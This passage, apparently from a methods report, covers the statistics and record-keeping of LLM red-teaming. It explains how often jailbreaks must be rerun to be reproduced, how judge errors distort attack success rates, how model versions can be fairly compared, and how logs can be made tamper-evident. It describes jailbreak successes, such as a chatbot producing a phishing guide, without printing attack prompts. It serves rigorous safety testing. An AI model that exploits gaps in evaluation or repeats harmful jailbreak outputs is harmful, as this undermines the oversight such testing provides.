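P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K
```

If each attempt independently produces the failure with probability p, the tester needs K = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it again.

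| Success rate per attempt (p) | Chance that a single rerun fails | Attempts for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,995 |

A jailbreak that works one time in five is a serious weakness, because an attacker can ask again. But someone who reruns it once will fail to reproduce it four times out of five.

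If all K attempts fail, the same formula gives a 95 per cent upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K when K is large. The success rate could therefore still be about 3 per cent after 100 failed attempts. After one failed attempt it could be as high as 95 per cent, so a single refusal rules out very little.

Nobody knows p in advance. Request 37 produced the phishing guide on its only attempt, but a request with a p of 0.05 would do that one time in 20, so 14 reruns might not be enough. Request 37 was also one of 100 requests, and in a list that long a few unlikely ones will succeed by luck.

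Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how often unsafe answers recur. They collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from two small open models, then 150 new answers to each prompt. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 764 of the 771 prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer drew another. With Gemma 3n E4B, which gave unsafe answers much less often, only 76 of 84 did. The other eight prompts may draw unsafe answers very rarely, or the automated judge may have wrongly marked the original answers unsafe. In a check of 200 answers, a human disagreed with about one in five of the judge's unsafe verdicts.

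The same data show that the list of failing prompts can grow while the overall failure rate stays about the same. Qwen's overall share of unsafe answers went from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent, but the number of prompts known to fail doubled to 1,554, including 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had looked safe after five answers.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates for a single prompt stabilise after about 20 to 50 answers. That is a reasonable number for common failures, but a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of answers has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 attempts. Larsen found that the verdict from one Llama 3.1 8B response matched the verdict from many responses for 92.5 per cent of requests. This is reassuring about the model's typical behaviour, but an attacker needs only one exception to succeed.

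The formula applies to one request, and a list of requests can behave very differently. The March result of 20 out of 100 could mean that every request works a fifth of the time, or that 20 requests always work and 80 never do. With 14 attempts per request, the ASR would rise to about 96 per cent in the one case and stay at 20 in the other. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) covers the ground between them by letting p vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two shape parameters, α and β. For large K, the expected ASR is then approximately:

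```
ASR(K) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × K^(−α)
```

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.25 and β = 1, the average p is still 0.2, but 14 attempts achieve only slightly more than half of the goals.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B. Their language-model judge flagged no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it flagged at least one success for half of the requests. Part of this rise may come from judge error, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100 has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100 harmless answers. Someone should therefore read a rare "success" before counting it as a reproduction.

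When an attack adapts to earlier refusals, its successive tries are not independent, so the tester should repeat the whole attack from the beginning and count each complete run as one attempt.

### Before anyone writes "not reproduced"

The arithmetic suggests that a record should state at least the following before it calls a finding "not reproduced":

- how many successes the original tester had with the same input, and in how many attempts
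- how many valid attempts the rerun made, leaving out timeouts and errors
- whether the attempts were independent, with new seeds and no stored answers
- the highest success rate that the rerun still allows
- any known difference in the final input text, settings, judge or snapshot

The chatbot's refusal of request 37 in June meets almost none of these conditions, and it came from version 2, so it was not a rerun of the March finding. If the developer still offers version 1 and the tester gets 100 refusals from it, a useful entry would be "no success in 100 independent attempts with the March settings; a rate of up to 3 per cent remains possible".

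How strongly those refusals suggest a change depends on the original evidence. If request 37 had worked in 20 of 100 attempts in March, 100 refusals would be overwhelming evidence that something had changed, since a request that works 20% of the time would be refused 100 times in a row only about twice in ten billion tries. But the request was tried only once in March, and it worked. A request that works 1% of the time would be refused 100 times in a row more than a third of the time, so the March result may have been a rare success on a system that hasn't changed. The original tester could have prevented this ambiguity by repeating the successful request 50 or 100 times that day.

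Testers can usually run a few hundred attempts of a short text attack. They may not be able to run that many when an AI agent works for hours on each attempt, and a tester who can manage only five should record the result as "inconclusive".

Rerunning the whole list is easier to interpret. If each of the 100 requests has a 0.2 probability of succeeding, an unchanged chatbot will usually produce between 12 and 28 successes. A rerun with 17 successes would therefore reproduce the rate, even if many of them came from different requests than in the original run.

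### A new team, the same weakness

A rerun repeats the original tester's mistakes along with the inputs. For example, Kozłowski's program would have sent Claude the wrong prompt on every rerun. A rerun can also fail for a trivial reason, such as a new filter that blocks the recorded wording and little else. A new team that writes its own inputs and chooses its own judge avoids both problems.

Rebuilding a published attack is only a partial reproduction, because the idea is still the original tester's, and even that is hard. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the help of the published code. The mean attack success rate was 66.5 per cent from the paper alone and 86.3 per cent with the code, compared with 77.0 per cent in the original papers. For one attack, using the code raised the rate by almost 49 percentage points. They attribute most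 of the difference to details that papers tend to leave out, such as default settings. A team that gets a low rate from a written description should therefore suspect a missing detail before it suspects exaggeration. The rates with the code also differed from the published ones, so even a successful rebuild may not be quite the same attack.

Whether a new team should see the original inputs depends on what the checker wants to know. A team that has seen them will probably try something similar, so a success mainly shows that the approach survives small changes. A success by a team that hasn't seen them is better evidence of a general weakness, but a failure by that team is even harder to interpret than one by a team that has.

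Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as the same weakness. If the new team gets a guide to sending fake invoices, the chatbot has broken the same ban on helping with fraud, but the team hasn't shown that it will still explain how to build a phishing website. A team that can't get the chatbot to break the ban should report its hours and attempts, so that readers can tell a week of expert work from a few hours of casual testing.

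## When can results on two model versions be compared?

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one set of attempts, but people usually want it to support a wider claim, such as "version 2 is safer than version 1". Chouldechova and colleagues compare this inference to one drawn from a medical trial. If 65 per cent of patients survive on a new drug and 40 per cent on the old one, those figures describe the patients in the trial. Calling the new drug better treats the figures as estimates for patients in general. That conclusion would not follow if one figure measured survival over two years and the other over three, yet red teamers often compare rates that differ in much the same way.

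### What a rate is an estimate of

Behind every ASR is a quantity that the tester is trying to estimate, the probability that an attack achieves its goal. In the account that Chouldechova and colleagues give, four choices fix that quantity:

- the threat model
- the goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the tester's list stands for
- the success criteria, meaning the ideal definition of a harmful answer, which any judge only approximates
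- the aggregation, meaning the rule that turns several attempts at a goal into one result

Two rates can show which system is safer only if these choices match and both rates measure the quantity accurately.

One published comparison of two attacks fails because it aggregated responses differently for each. The researchers reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for a rival, and concluded that theirs was more effective. They collected 392 responses to each request for their own attack and counted a success if the judge accepted the best one, but collected only one response per request for the rival. A request with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the difference in sampling may explain most of the gap.

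The rival method had produced 500 variants of each input while searching for a good one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have taken its best result from 392 of these. That test requires the responses to the variants, which only a detailed log would contain. If the log has a verdict for every attempt, readers can calculate the success rate for one attempt or for the best of 392, but they can't calculate the rate for one attempt from the best-of-392 rate alone.

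The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 64 to 32 per cent on the open model Vicuna, but lost by 16 to 66 per cent after they limited both to five responses per request. They also cut the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Success criteria vary just as much. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jailbreak studies whose definitions of success range from the absence of a refusal to a breach of OpenAI's or Meta's policy. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack type scored 96.0 per cent under keyword matching, the highest of eight, but 2.7 per cent under a language-model judge, the lowest. Readers can't correct for such differences by treating some judges as stricter than others, because which judge is stricter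 can depend on the attack. A trained classifier scored this attack far higher than the language-model judge did, but it found no successes in 150 cases of another attack, where the language-model judge found 56.

Lists of goals can differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that comparing a model's attack success rate (ASR) on adult content with its ASR on hate speech may be like comparing scores on a beginner's exam with scores on a graduate one. The same problem arises if the tester replaces half of the requests between March and June.

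The running example does fairly well on these four choices:

| Choice | March, version 1 | June, version 2 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer who can send text | Same | Yes |
| Goals | 100 requests | Same 100 requests | Yes |
| Success criteria | Developer's policy, as judge J1 applies it | Developer's policy, as judge J2 applies it | Only if the update left the definition of success alone |
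| Aggregation | One attempt per goal | One attempt per goal | Yes |

If the tester rewrote the judge's instructions so that vague answers no longer count, the two rates measure different things. If J2 only applies the old definition more accurately, the rates estimate the same thing with different errors, which is easier to correct. The policy can also change. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues tested requests against it, so the record should include the policy's text as well as its name.

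Benchmarks also change between versions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns readers not to treat its better overall result as evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators have all changed since version 0.5.

### Twenty against eight

Could chance alone explain a fall from 20 successes to 8? The simplest test treats the March and June results as two unrelated samples of 100. If both versions had the same true rate, the best estimate of it would be the average, 14 per cent. The test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce:

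```
z = (0.20 − 0.08) / √(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 2.45
```

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.4 per cent of the time.

But the samples are related, because the tester sent the same 100 requests both times. Suppose the saved results look like this:

| | Succeeded on version 2 | Failed on version 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on version 1 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
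| Failed on version 1 | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

McNemar's exact test ignores the 82 requests that had the same result both times and looks at the 18 that changed. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of the 18 would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is then:

```
p = 2 × P(3 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 988 / 262,144 ≈ 0.0075
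```

This is about half the probability from the unpaired test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, explains that pairing makes the test more powerful by controlling for the difficulty of each item. The software library in *evalci* (2026) uses the exact calculation when fewer than 25 items changed and an approximation otherwise.

The success rates alone, 20 per cent in March and 8 per cent in June, don't determine how strong the evidence of a change is. If all eight successes in June were also successes in March, 12 outcomes changed, all from success to failure, and p is about 0.0005. If none of them were, 28 outcomes changed, 20 from success to failure and eight from failure to success, and p is about 0.036. Nguyen and colleagues therefore include the outcome of every request in their list of what a tester should keep.

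A low p-value can still mislead if the requests resemble one another. A list with 20 topics in five wordings each contains less information than 100 separate requests, because a version that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that allows for such clusters and for comparisons among more than two systems. Comparing more versions also raises the chance of a false alarm. Five versions make ten pairs, and a simple correction divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by ten, to 0.005. The example's p of 0.0075 would not meet that threshold.

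A tester also has to decide which requests the claim covers. NIST AI 800-3 separates accuracy on a test's items from accuracy on the wider range of items they represent, and each has its own margin of error. Sending each of the 100 requests fifty times would give a precise estimate of the rate for those requests, but only a longer list could greatly reduce the uncertainty about other requests.

### A fall produced by the judge

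A significance test takes the judge's verdicts as the truth. To see how much this matters, let *a* be the true rate, the share of responses that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give the ASR that the judge will report on average:

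```
expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)
```

If 10 per cent of responses were harmful in both months, a change of judge could still produce the whole fall:

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, March | 0.92 | 0.12 | 9.2 of 10 | 10.8 of 90 | 20% |
| J2, June | 0.80 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 8% |

More than half of the successes in March are then false alarms. Both significance tests would probably still report a real difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured this effect with simulated and real judges. Tests meant to have a 5 per cent false-positive rate had a far higher rate on uncorrected scores, but stayed close to 5 per cent after a correction based on a small set of human labels.

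The easiest check is to rescore both sets of saved responses with the same judge, such as J2. If the ASR for the March responses drops to the expected 8 per cent, the improvement disappears. If it stays at about 20 per cent, the chatbot probably did change. A person could then read the responses to the requests whose results differ between the months, since the conclusion depends mostly on those.

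Even a single judge can be more accurate on one version than on the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how well automated judges perform on attacks, using 6,642 responses labelled by people. On unmodified harmful requests, one judge correctly classified 45 per cent of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures probably understate the judge's accuracy in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But they show that a judge's accuracy on version 1 is a poor guide to its accuracy on version 2, so the tester needs labelled samples from both.

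With those labels, it is possible to correct the rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 that solves the equation above for the true rate:

```
a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

March: (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.92 − 0.12) = 0.10
June:  (0.08 − 0) / (0.80 − 0) = 0.10
```

The correction adds uncertainty. Suppose the tester estimated J1's error rates from 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. Lee and colleagues' recommended method then gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for March of zero to about 23 per cent. Most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from the harmless responses, because nine in ten of the chatbot's answers are harmless. The tester should therefore label more harmless responses. In an example this small, it would be simpler to have people read all 200 responses. The correction is more useful for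 tests with tens of thousands of responses.

A company can also use the formula to set a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. If a company wants no more than 5 per cent of responses to be harmful and uses J1, the limit on the reported rate is 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 16 per cent.

### Three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes close to a fair comparison of three Claude models and shows how hard it is to achieve one. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful goals and the same two types of attack. A response counted as harmful if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. By that standard, the newest model had the highest attack success rate (ASR), at 8.19 per cent.

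Because Franco saved each judge's verdicts, it was easy to calculate the results under other rules:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the weakest depends on the rule, so that part of the ranking means little unless the rule is stated. Judges on a panel may also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests that judges consistently got wrong even though they agreed almost unanimously.

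The bigger problem is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer language model to write the attacks. The rise from 2.72 to 8.19 per cent might therefore reflect a weaker target, a stronger attacker or both. The panel also saw only responses that an automatic scorer had flagged, and the later round used a different scorer for one attack type.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain all the results, because it should make every kind of attack more successful. But under one attack type, the success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. This argument is reasonable, although Fable 5.1 could have improved on child safety while the new attacker inflated its other scores. Franco also argues that the gap between the Fable models for the same attack type is exactly zero if one leaves out empty responses. This argument is weaker, because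 the report's table gives 9.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent for Fable 5.1.

Leaving out empty responses also means that the two models are no longer compared on the same attempts, because Fable 5 returned text for 56 per cent of attempts and Fable 5.1 for 76 per cent. The unadjusted rates, which include empty responses, are the better guide to what an attacker would get from each model. A comparison of how the models behave when they do respond would at least have to be limited to goals that both answered.

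Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle most of this. Franco acknowledges that but had not done it. Using the old attacker on Fable 5.1 would also have worked. Both attackers were open models running on local machines, so a tester could have held the attacker fixed.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) also supports Franco's general conclusion that newer versions aren't reliably safer. It compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to be explained by chance.

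A comparison also depends on which versions a tester includes. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) tracked how far security lags behind functionality in AI-written code. For three Chinese developers, this gap narrowed between the first and newest versions but widened at a version in between, which a comparison of only the first and newest would miss. The widening appeared when the researchers allowed 50 attempts per task, but not with one attempt.

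### Old attacks on new versions

Software engineers keep regression sets, fixed collections of tests that they rerun after each change to catch old faults that have come back. A red team can do the same with its old attacks. Rerunning them takes little work, and because the inputs stay the same, it allows paired comparisons. If an old attack still works, as FAR.AI found with a public jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor, the new model still has the weakness. If the attack fails, the new model may be safer, but there are several other possible explanations.

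Luck alone can make an unchanged chatbot look safer. If each of the 100 requests works a fifth of the time, and the tester keeps only the 20 that succeeded in March, about four of them would succeed again, and the developer would appear to have fixed 16 failures. Retesting the 80 requests that failed in March would reveal the mistake, because about 16 of them would now succeed. In the example, five of the 20 earlier successes worked again on version 2, which is close to what luck alone would produce, but only three of the 80 earlier failures succeeded, far fewer than the expected 16.

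Luck also plays a part in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small base models, three for each of 25 collections of training data. Models trained on the same collection differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They tested the 150 resulting models on more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts, collecting 20 responses per prompt from each model, and measured how closely the models agreed on which prompts got past a refusal.

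Results on two copies of the same base model had an average correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for two base models trained on the same data with different seeds. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67 per cent of pairs that shared a base model, but in 27 per cent of pairs that shared only the training data.

An old regression set should therefore remain a good test if version 2 is version 1 with different safety training. If the developer trained a new base model, some old attacks will probably fail for reasons unrelated to safety, and others that used to fail may start to work. In Chang and colleagues' study, however, the prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model trained from a different seed. The study used models with a billion parameters or fewer and counted answers that weren't refusals,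 so the results may be different for a large commercial model.

An old attack may also do worse on the new version because its author developed it against the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks tuned on the target itself from attacks tuned on another model and then transferred. Inputs refined on version 1 are tuned on the target in March but transferred in June, even if their text is identical. A real attacker would adapt to version 2. To measure that risk, the tester has to develop new attacks with the same amount of time and number of attempts, but then both the attack and the model have changed, as in Franco's test.

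If version 1 is still available, the tester can run both the old and the new attacks on both versions. Suppose the old attacks, from March, succeed 20 per cent of the time on version 1 and 8 per cent on version 2, while the new ones succeed 22 and 19 per cent of the time. Version 2 is then much better at resisting the old attacks but hardly better at resisting an attacker who has had time to adapt. A record that contains only the March attacks would make the improvement look much larger. If version 1 is gone, the tester should report the results for old and new attacks separately and make the paired comparison only for the old attacks.

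### When the developer has seen the test

A developer who receives the 100 requests may train the next version to refuse them. Failures are reported so that developers can fix them, but after this training, the score on those requests no longer measures how the model handles similar requests it hasn't seen. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to show that repeating a procedure exactly doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. A test set that ends up in the training data can't be used to compare versions from before and after that training.

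Test prompts can end up in a model's training data without anyone intending it. Chang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a public training dataset that includes jailbreaks collected from the wild, and some of their test prompts were among those jailbreaks. They removed prompts that shared enough eight-word sequences with the training data. Outsiders can't run that check on a commercial model whose training data are secret.

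Testers can withhold some requests from the developer. Suppose a tester discloses 50 of 100 requests and keeps the other 50 private, and that ten requests in each half succeeded against version 1 in March. If one disclosed request and nine private ones succeed against version 2, the developer has probably taught the model little beyond refusing the disclosed requests. If both halves fall to about four successes, the improvement is more general. With only 50 requests in each half, small differences between the halves could easily be due to chance.

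Test requests sent to a hosted model can't be kept fully private, because the provider receives them. The tester should replace some of the private requests from time to time and record when each request first went to the provider, when the developer received it in a report and when it became public. Later readers can then leave out the requests that the developer could have trained on.

### When to retest, and what to call the result

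Retesting everything after every change would be expensive, and some changes don't require new attempts at all. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The developer released a new snapshot or pointed the alias at a different one | Rerun the whole regression set, then adapt the attacks |
| The operator changed the system prompt, filters or tools | Rerun the whole regression set |
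| The backend fingerprint changed, or the probe answers no longer match | Rerun the most serious findings and look for an explanation |
| The developer announced a fix | Repeat the reported inputs many times, then try new wordings |
| Somebody published a new attack | Try it on the goals of earlier findings, including those marked as mitigated |
| The tester corrected or replaced the judge | Rescore the saved responses |
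| Nothing, for several months | Rerun a sample, in case of a silent update |

The result of a retest belongs to one finding on one version. A single label for the finding as a whole would be misleading, because version 1 may still have customers long after version 2 has stopped giving the harmful answer. Four labels cover most cases:

- **Open:** the attack has worked on this version, and no later test gives good reason to think that it has stopped working.
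- **Mitigated:** the developer has identified a change meant to stop the attack, and both the old inputs and newly adapted ones have failed, with the amount of effort stated.
- **Not reproduced:** enough valid attempts have failed, but nobody has established why.
- **Returned:** the attack works on this version after an earlier one had the label "mitigated" or "not reproduced".

"Mitigated" is a better word than "fixed", because no number of failed attacks can prove that a weakness is gone. The difference between "mitigated" and "not reproduced" matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the result, because without knowing why an attack stopped working, they cannot tell which later change might bring it back. A version that has had too few attempts to receive any of the four labels stays "inconclusive".

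The history of the phishing guide might continue like this, with invented results from October onwards:

| Month | Version | Evidence | Status on that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | One success in one attempt, confirmed by an expert | Open |
| June | 2 | One refusal | Inconclusive |
| October | 2 | No success in 100 attempts; a rate of up to 3 per cent remains possible | Not reproduced |
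| November | 2 | Developer explains that it trained version 2 on fraud requests; a new team fails after 30 hours | Mitigated |
| January | 3 | Six successes in 100 attempts with the March input | Returned |

Six successes after none in 100 are unlikely to be luck, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The November entry stays in the record alongside the January one because it was a fair description of version 2 and may still be. The developer can start by looking at what changed between versions 2 and 3, since the cause is probably there. Version 1 is still marked as open, and a customer who never upgraded can see that at a glance.

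## How can an auditor tell that records were not altered or selected?

The record of the March test lists 20 successes in 100 attempts with one attack script. An auditor who receives it in September has three worries. Somebody may have changed the verdicts since March. The tester may have tried ten scripts and reported only one. Or the record may have been false from the start, because the tester invented the responses or a different model produced them.

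| Mechanism | Changed later? | Runs left out? | False from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or hash chain | Exposes the change, if the auditor has an independent copy of the hash | No help | No help |
| Signature | The same, and shows who vouched for the file | No help | Shows whom to hold responsible |
| Trusted timestamp | Stops a later version from passing as the original | No help | No help |
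| Transparency log | Exposes edits and deletions | Only if somebody submitted the run | No help |
| Registered plan, numbered runs | No help | Exposes gaps | No help |
| Comparison with the provider's log | Some help | Exposes extra calls | Shows whether the calls took place |
| Random sample chosen by the auditor | Some help | Works if the sample comes from the provider's log | Catches widespread invention |
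| Secure hardware, zero-knowledge proof | Some help | No help alone | Links the output to a stated model |

### Changes made afterwards

Hashing works as well for logs as for weights. Tetteh and colleagues' tool writes a manifest for every run, with the seed, the hashes of the input files and the full command used to start it. If somebody later swaps an input file, the new file's hash will not match the one in the manifest.

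Separate hashes don't show whether somebody has removed a record. A hash chain does, because each hash also covers the one before it:

```
hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), record n)
```

Changing record 37 changes its hash and every later one. But anyone who can edit the file can recalculate the rest of the chain in a fraction of a second, and deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. The chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest hash. That hash is 64 characters long, so the tester can email it to the developer on the evening of the test.

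A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The tester signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody else can alter the file without invalidating the signature, but the tester can still sign a second version and discard the first. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) dismisses a signed receipt from an AI provider as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This somewhat undervalues receipts from signers with a reputation to lose, since a signature makes it easier to prove who lied.

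A trusted timestamp makes it harder to replace the file later. The tester sends the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the file existed by then, so a version rewritten in April can't pass for one from 11 March. The timestamp doesn't rule out an older file, so the tester can also begin the log with a number nobody could have known in advance, such as that day's output from a public randomness service.

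### Signed statements about each step

An attestation is a signed statement that a named party ran a named procedure on identified inputs and got identified outputs. Software engineers use attestations to check that a program came from the claimed source code. The in-toto standard defines a common format for attestations, which identifies the product by its hash and has a section for how it was made.

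SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a provenance record for a software build should contain and grades how hard the record would be to fake. At level 1, the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps. Red-team records could use similar grades, because a log that a tester writes and signs on a laptop is much easier to fake than one from a separate service that sends the requests itself and holds the key.

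In a simplified version of the in-toto layout, with invented hashes, the attestation for scoring the March responses might contain:

```
subject:    verdicts-march.json     sha256 71c0...
procedure:  judge J1, threshold 0.5, "unsure" counts as a failure
inputs:     responses-march.jsonl   sha256 9e4d...
            judge-j1-prompt.txt     sha256 02ab...
result:     20 successes in 100
finished:   11 March, 16:20
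signed by:  independent tester
```

The attack run has its own attestation, whose subject is the response file. If the hash in that attestation is also 9e4d..., the judge scored the same responses that the attack produced.

Model signing applies this method to weights. The developer hashes every file in a release and signs the list of hashes, so a tester with the developer's real public key can detect an impostor's files even if the impostor's website supplies matching hashes.

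An honest mistake can pass all these checks. Kozłowski's program could have put the wrong prompt label on the records of all 60 calls before signing them, and every signature would still have been valid.

### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but lets outsiders detect any change to old ones. Browsers rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left.

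To check that record 3 is in a log of eight, an auditor needs the record itself and three hashes: the one for record 4, the combined one for records 1 and 2, and the combined one for records 5 to 8. If hashing the record and combining it with these in order produces the published root, the record is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new records at the end.

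A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each root and comparing the roots they have signed. Every Eval Ever's maintainers promise not to edit accepted records, and a log like this would let outsiders check that promise.

For the March test, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. On 9 March, the tester signs the test plan, which includes a hash of the 100 requests, and gets a timestamp for it.
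2. On 10 March, the testing program sends the requests and signs an attestation for the responses.
3. On 11 March, the tester signs the attestation for the scoring and submits everything to a transparency log.
4. In September, the auditor hashes the files, checks the signatures and timestamps, and follows the 20 or so hashes from each entry to the root.
5. The auditor counts the verdicts.

If the tester changed two failures to successes in April, step 4 would reveal it, but all five steps would still succeed if the tester had made the same change on 11 March, before signing.

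### Runs that nobody recorded

In the March record, the tester states that they tried no other scripts, but the signature proves only that they made this statement. Suppose they actually tried ten scripts, each with a true success rate of 14 per cent. By luck alone, the best would typically achieve 19 or 20 of the 100 goals and the worst about 9. A tester could publish the best run to alarm readers, or a developer could publish the worst to reassure them, and the results could be accurate, signed and logged in either case.

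*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of this kind of selection, in which a leading AI lab tested 27 private variants of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, then published the top scorer.

An omitted run is harder to detect than an altered one because there is no file to check. To notice that a run is missing, the auditor needs some other reason to expect it.

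One reason to trust the records is a plan that the tester registered with a public archive before starting. For a red-team test, the plan should state the goals, the scripts, the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the judge and the grounds for excluding a result. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) examined whether AI auditors can trace a fault through the reports of other AI agents, and its plan was public before the main data collection. The data didn't support the registered hypothesis, and Arslan reported that first. Arslan also disclosed that one condition was impossible to run as registered and that an analysis requiring two human raters was never done. Without the plan, readers might not have known that either was missing.

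The study's most useful result came from an experiment outside the original plan, which Arslan labelled exploratory. Red teamers will often be in the same position, because a good attacker improvises. They can register a plan for measuring a rate and search for new attacks without one, as long as they say which results were planned. Testers can still get around registration by trying the scripts privately first, or by registering ten plans and publishing the results of one.

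Numbering every run helps with the second loophole. The testing program takes the next number from a shared counter and logs a start entry before it sends the first request, so a tester can't wait for the result before deciding whether the run counts. If the auditor receives runs 14 and 16, the tester has to account for run 15, even if it crashed after a minute. But a tester can avoid the counter by running the script somewhere else. Tetteh and colleagues list unlogged model calls among the hazards of AI safety tools, and inspecting the log won't reveal them.

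The developer may have its own record of the calls, which an auditor can compare with the tester's. In March, the tester made 355 calls to version 1: 100 attacks, 250 ordinary probes and five probes that the chatbot refused. If the developer's API log shows 1,255 calls from the tester's account, the tester has to explain the other 900, which would be enough for nine more scripts at 100 calls each. The developer can supply just the times and counts at first, without handing over any conversations. The invoice is a useful second check because both sides have a copy. Retries after network errors will cause some innocent differences, and the comparison would miss any calls made from a second account.

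The comparison is weaker when a developer tests its own models, because the same company controls both logs. An auditor could look for a record made for another purpose, such as a log of allocated computing time, which someone hiding a run might not think to change.

Auditors can also draw their own samples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls this approach commit-and-sample, and it has a long history in checking outsourced computing. The tester first publishes a cryptographic commitment to all the records, which is a value, such as a Merkle root, that fixes the records without revealing them. The tester can reveal them later but can't change them unnoticed. The auditor then picks records at random and asks to see them. If 5 per cent of a large set are false, 59 random records will probably include at least one false record. A single false record among thousands would probably escape,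 so an auditor should always examine the evidence for an existence proof directly.

Checking a sample of the tester's records against the developer's log can expose invented calls. To find omissions, the auditor has to draw calls from the developer's log and ask the tester for the matching records. With 900 of 1,255 calls missing from the tester's records, the first few draws would almost certainly include one of them.

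### Proof that the model gave the answer

A provider's log can confirm that a call took place, but the provider may have served a different model. Statistical tests of model identity can raise suspicion of a substitution. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can provide stronger evidence, though both need the provider's cooperation.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Outsiders can check that signature before they send in any data.

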